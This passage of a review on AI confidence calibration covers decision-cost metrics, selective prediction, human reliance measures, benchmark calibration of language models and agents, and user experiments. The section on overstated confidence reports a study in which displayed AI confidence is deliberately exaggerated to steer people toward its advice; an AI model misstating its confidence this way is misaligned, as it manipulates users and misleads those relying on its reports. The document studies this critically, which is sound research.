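Schneider and colleagues also tried three applications with realistic payoffs. In the first, a wind farm sold electricity a day ahead and paid a penalty for wrong forecasts. Models with a better ECE (in a version for numerical forecasts) tended to earn less, with a tau of −0.24. Two prior-weighted metrics matched earnings best, each with a tau of 0.16. But the middle 90% of results for both included negative values, so the paper's description of this alignment as stable is too strong. In the second application,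 a lender's costs varied with the size of each loan, and the prior-weighted metric for yes-or-no decisions matched the lender's payoffs best. In the third, which involved choosing loans within a fixed budget, the metric for selecting cases came second.

The ECE is still worth reporting as a diagnostic, because an average decision cost doesn't show why a model does badly, and poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. For the two-level model, an ECE of 0.073 is a sign that recalibration might help, and the decision curve confirms that it would prevent losses at thresholds of 2% and 40%. Schneider and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the ECE as extra information, but not as the main evidence that a method is good.

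### Accepting or rejecting a model's answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence value is above a threshold and leaves other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, often measured as the error rate. (For prediction sets, coverage instead means how often the set contains the right answer.) Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence values are informative, also lowers risk. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off, and researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve.

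Another common measure is the AUROC of confidence, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both measures depend only on how confidence ranks the answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of a system that states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. If it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, and it makes no mistakes at 80% coverage. But its ECE is about 0.20, and a doctor who accepts any answer with at least 95% confidence will accept all 20 mistakes. An engineer with enough labelled cases could find the right threshold, just above 0.99. Ranking measures therefore suit a system whose threshold is set from data, but they don't show whether a person can treat the stated confidence as the probability that an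 answer is right.

The AUROC of confidence is also hard to compare between systems. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECUASn* that two systems with different answers make different mistakes, so comparing their AUROCs is like comparing results on two different datasets. Servajean and Servajean add that a system that is better at a task has more information for judging its own answers. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology of the task ability an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the system's actual ability shows how much of the available information the confidence ratings use.

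In tests of three language models on three tasks, this ratio was always below 1. On one task, spotting whether someone had deleted "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's ability was more than twice that of the other two models, but the evidence didn't establish a practically important difference in the ratio. The method is designed for questions with two possible answers and relies on assumptions about how confidence arises.

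Estienne and colleagues designed the ECUAS metrics to judge answers and confidence values together. A wrong answer costs 1 if the user accepts it, a right answer costs nothing, and rejecting any answer costs γ. The user accepts an answer when the stated chance that it is wrong is at most γ. Since γ differs between users, the metric averages the cost over its possible values with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, where the developer chooses n. When there are many possible answers and u is 1 minus the stated confidence, the penalties for the two smallest whole-number choices of n are:

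| n | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer at 0.90 confidence | Wrong answer at 0.99 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u | u − ln u | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| 1 | u² | u² + 2(1 − u) | 1.81 | 1.98 |

A system that assigns zero confidence to every answer has a penalty of 1. With n = 0, the system in Servajean and Servajean's example has a penalty of 0.92, which is only slightly better, despite its perfect AUROC. As n grows, the metric approaches the ordinary error rate.

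The choice of n can change which system looks better. Estienne and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google language model, on 455 trivia questions and checked the answers by hand. They compared confidence values calculated from the probability of the generated text with values that the model stated when asked. The areas under the risk-coverage curves were almost identical, at 0.025 and 0.024. With n = 0, the calculated values were much better (0.27 against 0.46), but with n = 128, the stated values were slightly better because the answers given with them contained fewer errors.

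For high-stakes uses, Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. This gives the most weight to users who lose almost nothing by rejecting an answer, and such users hardly need the system. The objection that Schneider and colleagues raise against log loss also applies to this choice. A hospital that knows roughly what a second opinion costs could instead limit the average to realistic values of γ.

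### Measures taken on people

Real doctors may not apply a threshold consistently, so experiments also have to measure how doctors decide. In a common design, the doctor first judges a case alone, then sees the model's answer and confidence and gives a final judgment. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the doctor changes to the model's answer.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 50 patients, and the model is right in 30 cases and the doctor in the other 20. The doctor switches to the model's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where the model is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong.

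| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 36 of 50 disagreements | 72% |
| Under-reliance (rejecting right advice) | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Over-reliance (following wrong advice) | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Appropriate reliance | 24 + 8 of 50 | 64% |

A high switch rate is not good or bad in itself. If the doctor had switched every time, reliance would have been appropriate in 30 of the 50 cases (60%), so choosing when to switch added only two correct decisions.

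These rates depend on which cases the researcher counts. If the doctor and the model had also made the same mistake about 15 other patients, over-reliance would be 27 of 35 (77%) among all the model's errors, even though the doctor made those 15 mistakes before seeing any advice.

Luck also affects the rates. A doctor who follows a calibrated value of 0.90 will be wrong one time in ten, and each of those errors counts as over-reliance even if following the advice was the best choice. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* avoids this problem with a card game in which the researchers know the share of red cards in each pile. They compare a participant's final guess with the best guess given that share, not with the card that was drawn. They also report separate rates for rounds in which the participant's first guess was already the best one and rounds in which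 it was not. This method is hard to use outside such games because researchers rarely know the best decision.

Trust questionnaires measure an attitude. Someone can trust a model more yet make worse decisions with it, so self-reported trust cannot replace a measure of reliance.

Alignment errors measure whether combining a person's own confidence with the model's can mislead. Maximum alignment error is the largest drop in the probability of the event when one or both confidence values rise and neither falls. It was 0.60 in the earlier example with four groups of patients. Expected alignment error is an average, so a drop that affects few cases influences it less.

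The maximum and expected errors can give very different measures of the same change. In the worst-aligned group in the card game, the maximum error was 0.20 and the expected error 0.0069. Multicalibration reduced the maximum by 40%, to 0.12, and the expected error by about two-thirds, to 0.0024. The maximum is easier to understand but, like maximum calibration error, more sensitive to chance.

### Which demand each measure tests

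Each measure tests only some of the three requirements (calibration, usefulness and interpretability), so a model can score well and still fail a requirement that the measure does not test.

| Measure | What it tests | Can look good even if |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Calibration | Every patient receives the same value |
| Brier score, log loss | Calibration and usefulness together | The model is uninformative but the disease is rare |
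| Net benefit | Usefulness at a stated threshold | The values are wrong but on the right side of the threshold |
| AUROC of confidence, risk-coverage curve | Usefulness after someone has tuned the threshold | Every value is far too high |
| ECUAS | Calibration and usefulness for accepting or rejecting answers | The confidence values are uninformative but errors are rare |
| Appropriate reliance | Usefulness in a person's hands | People follow a good model without reading its confidence |
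| Alignment error | One part of interpretability: whether higher confidence means higher risk | Every patient receives the same value |

Torabian and Urner require that a doctor be able to recognise which patients share a confidence value, but none of these measures tests this. A direct test would show doctors pairs of patients and ask them whether the model gave both the same value.

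## How well calibrated current AI models are

Researchers can test a model's calibration without any human user by giving it questions with known answers and comparing its confidence values with how often its answers are correct. In such tests, AI models have often been overconfident, to varying degrees.

### Overconfidence in neural networks

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought poor calibration to wide attention. It found that the deep networks of the time were more accurate than networks from a decade earlier but much less well calibrated.

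The usual way of training these networks helps explain their overconfidence. Training reduces a network's log loss on the training cases. Once a large network classifies almost all of them correctly, it can lower the loss further mainly by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on a correctly classified case from 0.105 to 0.010. If the network is right on 80% of new cases, the same change raises its average loss on them from 0.54 to 0.93. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, corrected much of the overconfidence.

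That correction depends on new data resembling the data used for recalibration. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on data increasingly unlike their training data, such as images with more and more distortion. Accuracy fell and calibration got worse, even after recalibration on the original data. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, declined less.

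*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest image classifiers were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less when the data changed. Large or accurate models are therefore not necessarily overconfident.

### Three sources of a language model's confidence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its answer can be any text, so developers have to choose how to obtain a confidence value. They usually use the probability of the answer, a confidence number in the model's output text, or the agreement among repeated answers.

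The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 give 0.68. This is the chance that the model writes exactly these words, not the chance that they are true. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer in different words. If a model gives each a probability of 0.45, neither figure shows that the shared answer has a probability of 0.90. Long answers also tend to get low probabilities because they have more tokens. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, since the answer can be a single letter. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.60 and 0.20, the confidence value is 0.60/0.80 =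 0.75.

Many companies don't give users access to token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. They warn that this number, which is itself generated text, may partly reflect the wording of the request. Models also tend to use only a few values. On one task in Servajean and Servajean's experiments, Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point confidence scale.

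Developers measure agreement by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence value is 0.7. Free-text answers can count as the same if each implies the other, so "10 cents" matches "$0.10". But if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the confidence value is 1. This method also takes more computation, because the model has to write ten answers instead of one.

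### How preference training can damage calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. They typically use log loss, a proper scoring rule, so if answer A is right in 70% of similar contexts and answer B in 30%, the model does best by predicting 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

Developers then train the model to write responses that people prefer, which can make it overconfident. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and raters give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that still writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while a model that always writes A earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of writing A towards 1, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Developers usually limit how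 much this training can change the model, so the probability rarely reaches 1.

In the best-known example, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the original model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but the match was clearly worse after later training. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier research in which models' assessments of their own answers similarly became less reliable and more overconfident. It also describes newer training methods that penalise confident errors, so preference training need not be the last step that affects calibration.

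### Accuracy and calibration in 2026

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports models' accuracy and calibration error on 2,500 very difficult questions, with the models stating their confidence as a number. The calibration error resembles the expected calibration error (ECE), but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The first row of the table comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page of August 2025, and the other rows come from Scale Labs. The last column gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

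| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model in August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second most accurate model in September 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Most accurate model in September 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

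Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was little better calibrated than a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Another model with almost the same accuracy had less than half its calibration error. When the benchmark first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%. Part of the improvement in calibration since then comes from higher accuracy alone, because a model that always assigns 100% confidence becomes less overconfident as its accuracy rises.

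The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence. They accepted a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each of 1,000 answers, and 800 of them are right. A benchmark of the 200 questions it missed would show a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of zero. The organisers did not use newer models to select the questions, but those models probably share some of the older models' mistakes.

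ConfidenceBench uses 200 private multiple-choice questions, written by one of the researchers. They cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model has almost no way to determine, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the models' stated probabilities and compared them with 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence.

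Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Even a fairly accurate model can do this, since one that is right 70% of the time and always claims certainty scores 0.30. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence was not universal. Newer models were not always better calibrated.

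ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The tie at 0.103 makes that weak evidence, and the Brier score measures more than calibration. A comparison with their human volunteer is more informative. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Someone with that accuracy who stated 70.5% every time would score 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence did a lot to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a constant 82.7% would have scored 0.143. The model's confidence improved on this constant by much less than the volunteer's did.

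When a model states similar confidence for most of its answers, those values can be useless for deciding which answers to check. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering systems under a "clean" condition and one with buried evidence. With buried evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4, but only 81.4% of them were right. Its results were similar in the clean condition. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

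None of these results shows how well calibrated a model would be on the cases that a doctor or a court sees. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, but gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. On a benchmark with two easy questions for every hard one, it is right 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. In a clinic that sees three hard cases for every easy one, it would be right only 61% of the time.

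Benchmarks also need questions with answers that someone can check. Humanity's Last Exam uses short, unambiguous answers, which another language model marks. There is no such answer to check against when the question is whether a patient would have done better on a different drug, or whether a criminal sentence was too harsh. Even for factual questions, Liang and colleagues point out that researchers mark answers by different rules, such as requiring an exact match or only the same meaning, and then compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

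### Forecasts about unsolved problems

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model's confidence on unsolved problems. At their request, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each with an estimated chance of at least 50% that the model could prove or disprove it. The model stated a probability for each one, then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly formulated.

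| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 every time. The only conjecture to which it gave a probability of 0.90 remained open because the model reduced it to inequalities but could not prove them.

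The probabilities did help rank the conjectures. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. The evidence that the probabilities help with ranking is thin, because five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument.

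The selection of problems probably made the model look more overconfident here too. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates highest will include many that it overestimated, even if its estimates for all problems are right on average. The study has no forecasts below 0.50, so it cannot separate this effect from general overconfidence.

### One answer or the chance of solving the question

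A forecast made before an attempt and a confidence value for a finished answer estimate different things. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish response calibration, which is agreement with the correctness of one particular answer, from capability calibration, which is agreement with the chance that the model will answer the question correctly if asked again. The two can differ because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

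Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. Its chance of solving the question is 0.60. But each finished answer is either right or wrong, and an ideal confidence value for it would be 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues prove that

capability error = average response error − average variance of correctness,

where both errors are Brier scores. For a stated value of 0.60, the average response error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the capability error is zero. A perfect estimate of the model's ability still gets a response error of 0.24, purely because its answers vary.

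A doctor reading one answer needs to know whether it is right, while a hospital deciding which questions to send to a model, or how many attempts to pay for, needs to know the chance of success before the model answers. If each attempt has a chance μ of being right, and attempts are independent given μ, then at least one of k attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. Ten attempts with μ = 0.2 give a probability of 0.89, but this helps only if someone can recognise the right answer.

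Yang and colleagues asked three small open models to state their chance of success before answering questions from seven sets. They estimated each model's actual chance from 100 answers per question. Qwen3-8B had a capability error of 0.05 on school mathematics, but 0.41 on competition mathematics and 0.47 on a set of hard factual questions. Stating random numbers would have given errors of 0.28 and 0.31 on the two harder sets. The larger gpt-oss-20b did better on all three, with errors of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.19, but its error was also highest on the hard factual questions. A developer who checked either model only on school mathematics would have concluded that its stated confidence was reliable.

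Isotonic regression reduced Qwen3-8B's error on the factual questions from 0.47 to 0.03, but it needed questions of the same kind with known answers. The low error also doesn't prove that the values distinguish between questions, because a constant close to zero would do well on such a hard set. For Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, generally gave the best results. A probe takes less computation to run than generating a single token, but it requires training data and access to the model's internals.

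### Agents and errors over many steps

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching for documents, reading them and deciding what to look up next. Confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues describe an agent with two steps that each succeed half the time. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two values gives 0.25 for the whole task. But the true chance of completing the task is 0.5 if both steps need the same coin flip to land heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

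They therefore propose to judge an agent's forecasts for the whole task, using the following protocol:

1. At every step, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed.
2. The analyst compares each of these forecasts with the final outcome and computes an ECE over all of them.
3. For early and late steps separately, the analyst subtracts the success rate from the average forecast, so that positive gaps mean overconfidence.
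4. The analyst compares the forecasts with a simple baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

Lin and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, agents answered 300 questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps. In the second, agents did chores in a simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Agent and task | Tasks completed | ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
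|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident in the late steps. Gemini was the only frontier model tested, and its overconfidence in those steps was measured on only 13 forecasts, so the evidence from long tasks comes entirely from small models. Gemini completed more tasks than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but was worse calibrated.

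Agents are overconfident late in a run partly because successful runs tend to finish early. On household chores, Qwen3.5-9B finished the easiest type in 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, whereas the hardest type took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run that is still going near step 50 will probably fail, and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. The number of steps taken separated successful runs from failures better than the agents' own forecasts did, with AUROCs of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's 0.29 is below 0.5, which means that its higher forecasts tended to go with failure. On the question task, however, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did.

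For Qwen2.5-32B, recalibration with a single isotonic regression curve reduced the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the gaps at late steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the ECE to less than 0.001 by giving nearly every forecast the same value, which made the forecasts useless for spotting runs that were about to fail.

The simulated household includes a planner that measures how far the agent is from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first step that took an agent further away. When agents made such a mistake, it came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Their average confidence in the mistaken action was 0.86 and 0.84, respectively. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's succeeded, because undoing the mistake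 used up too many of the 50 steps.

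## Experiments on how people act on AI confidence

A confidence value improves a decision only if the person who sees it responds sensibly. Researchers test this by giving people similar cases with and without a confidence value, or with values of different quality, and comparing their decisions.

### More trust without more accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more by making a prediction, seeing some information about the AI, and then choosing between their own prediction and the AI's. For half of the participants, this information included a well-calibrated confidence value, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.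 Participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

When participants saw no confidence values, they switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Shown the values, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. This was true even of participants who had to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Yet final decisions were no more accurate when participants saw confidence values.

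Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI and the participants found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, most participants already agreed with it, so extra trust changed few answers. When the AI was unsure, the participants' own predictions were no better than the AI's. On a question with two possible answers, a calibrated AI is right at least half the time even when it is unsure. If its confidence is 0.55 and a participant is right in 52% of such cases, the participant should still follow the AI.

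Low confidence is therefore a reason to reject an AI's advice only for someone who knows more about those cases than the AI. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by giving half the participants an AI that didn't use marital status, the most informative feature, and telling them about the omission. This made no clear difference, perhaps because that AI was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84%). The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

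Cases that are hard for doctors can also be hard for AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of Barrett's oesophagus, examiners who switched to a wrong decision after incorrect AI guidance tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessments in these cases were often unstable. The study did not test whether showing a probability would have helped.

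### When overstated confidence helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether deliberately exaggerated confidence values could work better than calibrated ones. It used the four tasks described earlier (paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes). The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned whether a particular answer was right.

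| Task | Participants alone | Participants after seeing advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

In every task, participants would have done better by copying the advice. They left their answers unchanged about half the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model of when people change their answers and by how much. They then searched for the confidence values that, according to the model, would lead people to the best final answers, while keeping the recommended answer the same. If z is the log-odds of the recommended answer, the value shown is σ(αz + β), where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The constant β sets a minimum confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a calibrated 0.50 appears as 0.73, 0.60 as 0.80 and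 0.90 as 0.96.

In an experiment with 50 Americans per task, some participants saw the AI's original confidence values and others saw exaggerated ones. Exaggerating the values improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 points on the cities task.

These participants had been underusing advice that was better than their own judgment, so anything that pushed them towards it was likely to help. In the simulations, exaggerating the AI's confidence added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. The same push could lower the accuracy of an expert who is right more often than the AI. Participants also didn't know how accurate they were themselves, so telling them might have achieved part of the gain without misstating the AI's confidence.

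Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or study how people would adapt to the exaggeration over time.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Exaggerated confidence does the most damage when the advice is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles before and after seeing a scripted AI's answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It rose by only 2 points on the seven where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

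Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated and the second kind miscalibrated, but a single answer cannot be either. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes wrong with high confidence, and this scheme would count those answers as miscalibrated. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels even when the labels are misleading, but not how much people would gain if a developer recalibrated a real model. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with helpful labels may have been easier to correct.

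In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing people an AI's uncertainty helps them at all. They asked 445 people to make 40 predictions each about incomes, credit risks or students' grades, and told them after each one whether they were right. Some participants had no AI, some saw its prediction, and some saw its prediction and uncertainty. The prediction alone improved accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty improved it a little more, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Only 2 of the 150 participants who saw the prediction alone outperformed the AI, as did 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty.

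Marusich and colleagues describe the uncertainty as well calibrated because the AI's Brier scores were low for cases it got right and high for cases it got wrong. Almost any model would pass this check, because when there are two possible answers, a wrong model has given the true answer a probability below 0.5, which makes its squared error greater than 0.25. The check also requires the true answers, which are unknown for new cases, and Marusich and colleagues say they did not design the method for deployment. Their results are modest evidence that showing uncertainty is better than hiding it, but they did not compare calibrated values with miscalibrated ones.

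### The card game

A perfectly calibrated value can still mislead someone whose own confidence is poorly aligned with it. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested how much this matters with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, stated their confidence that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers before learning the result. Participants earned £0.12 per point.

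The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. It gave each confidence value to two piles, one with a percentage of red cards above that value and the other with a percentage below it by the same amount. For example, it might give a value of 46% to a pile that was 60% red and another that was 32% red. The AI's values could not distinguish these piles, but a participant who saw a fair sample of the cards often could.

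The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show:

- In the least aligned group, the selection favoured black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's value and red cards when it was less red. For piles with the same AI value, participants therefore tended to be less confident of red when red was more likely.
- A second group saw a selection that exaggerated the real difference between the two piles.
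- A third group saw a random selection.

The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the least aligned group, 0.10 in the second group and 0.06 in the third. When participants' first guess was not the best one for the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess.

Two example rounds illustrate the cause. Suppose the AI's value is 69% and the pile is 55% red. In the second group, the selection favours black, so the participant may wrongly guess black, but the AI's 69% correctly favours red. Suppose instead that the AI's value is 46% and the pile is 60% red. In the least aligned group, the selection again favours black, and the AI's 46% does too, which supports the wrong guess.

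The choice of cards changed the quality of participants' own evidence as well as their alignment with the AI. Separating good first guesses from bad ones reduced this problem, but the groups still made mistakes on different piles. The theory of alignment also explains only part of the difference between groups. It describes a limit on how well a person can do by treating higher confidence as a sign of higher probability, and this limit was almost the same in every group. Most of the difference came from how well participants used the confidence values they saw.

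ECE, the usual measure of calibration, would not have singled out the least aligned group as a problem. The AI was equally well calibrated by design in all three groups, but its measured ECE happened to be lowest in that group, at 0.036, compared with 0.090 and 0.055 in the others.

A fourth group saw the same misleading selections as the least aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's confidence values separately for four levels of participants' confidence, using about 6,200 recorded rounds from other participants. This raised the rate of best final guesses by only 2 percentage points, whether the first guess was good or bad, and the evidence for an increase was strong only when it was good.

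This smaller gain is more relevant to a hospital, which can adjust a model's confidence values but cannot choose what its doctors notice about a patient. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data or finer adjustments.

### Correcting for how people read probabilities

People may misread a calibrated value even when it fits well with what they know. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

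w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When the distortion parameter γ is 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated probability of 0.10 feels like 0.17, 0.50 feels like 0.46 and 0.90 feels like 0.79. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* proposes correcting for this distortion by showing people a number that will feel like the calibrated one. Its formula changes a calibrated 0.10 to about 0.05 and 0.80 to about 0.94.

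The researchers tested the idea on two tasks. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, before and after seeing the model's estimate. Each participant judged 20 cases with one of five versions of the model: the original, a version recalibrated by isotonic regression, each of these with the prospect-theory correction, and a control in which forecasts and outcomes were unrelated.

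Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it hardly changed the correlation between the model's values and participants' ratings. That correlation was highest with both recalibration and the correction, although for loans it was not significantly higher than with the correction alone. Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly between the versions, apart from the control.

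A higher correlation does not mean better decisions. Halving every probability would leave the correlation unchanged, even though people might then cancel far too few outings. Someone who should cancel whenever the chance of rain is above 30% is right to treat 40% and 90% alike, but doing so lowers the correlation.

The correction also spreads the values out, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation by itself. The control had a similar spread and a lower correlation, but its participants saw the forecasts fail repeatedly, so they had good reason to ignore them. Decisions could be compared directly in the loan task, because participants earned or lost money depending on whether borrowers repaid. The paper gives only the average bonus for the whole group, $0.31, and doesn't compare the versions.

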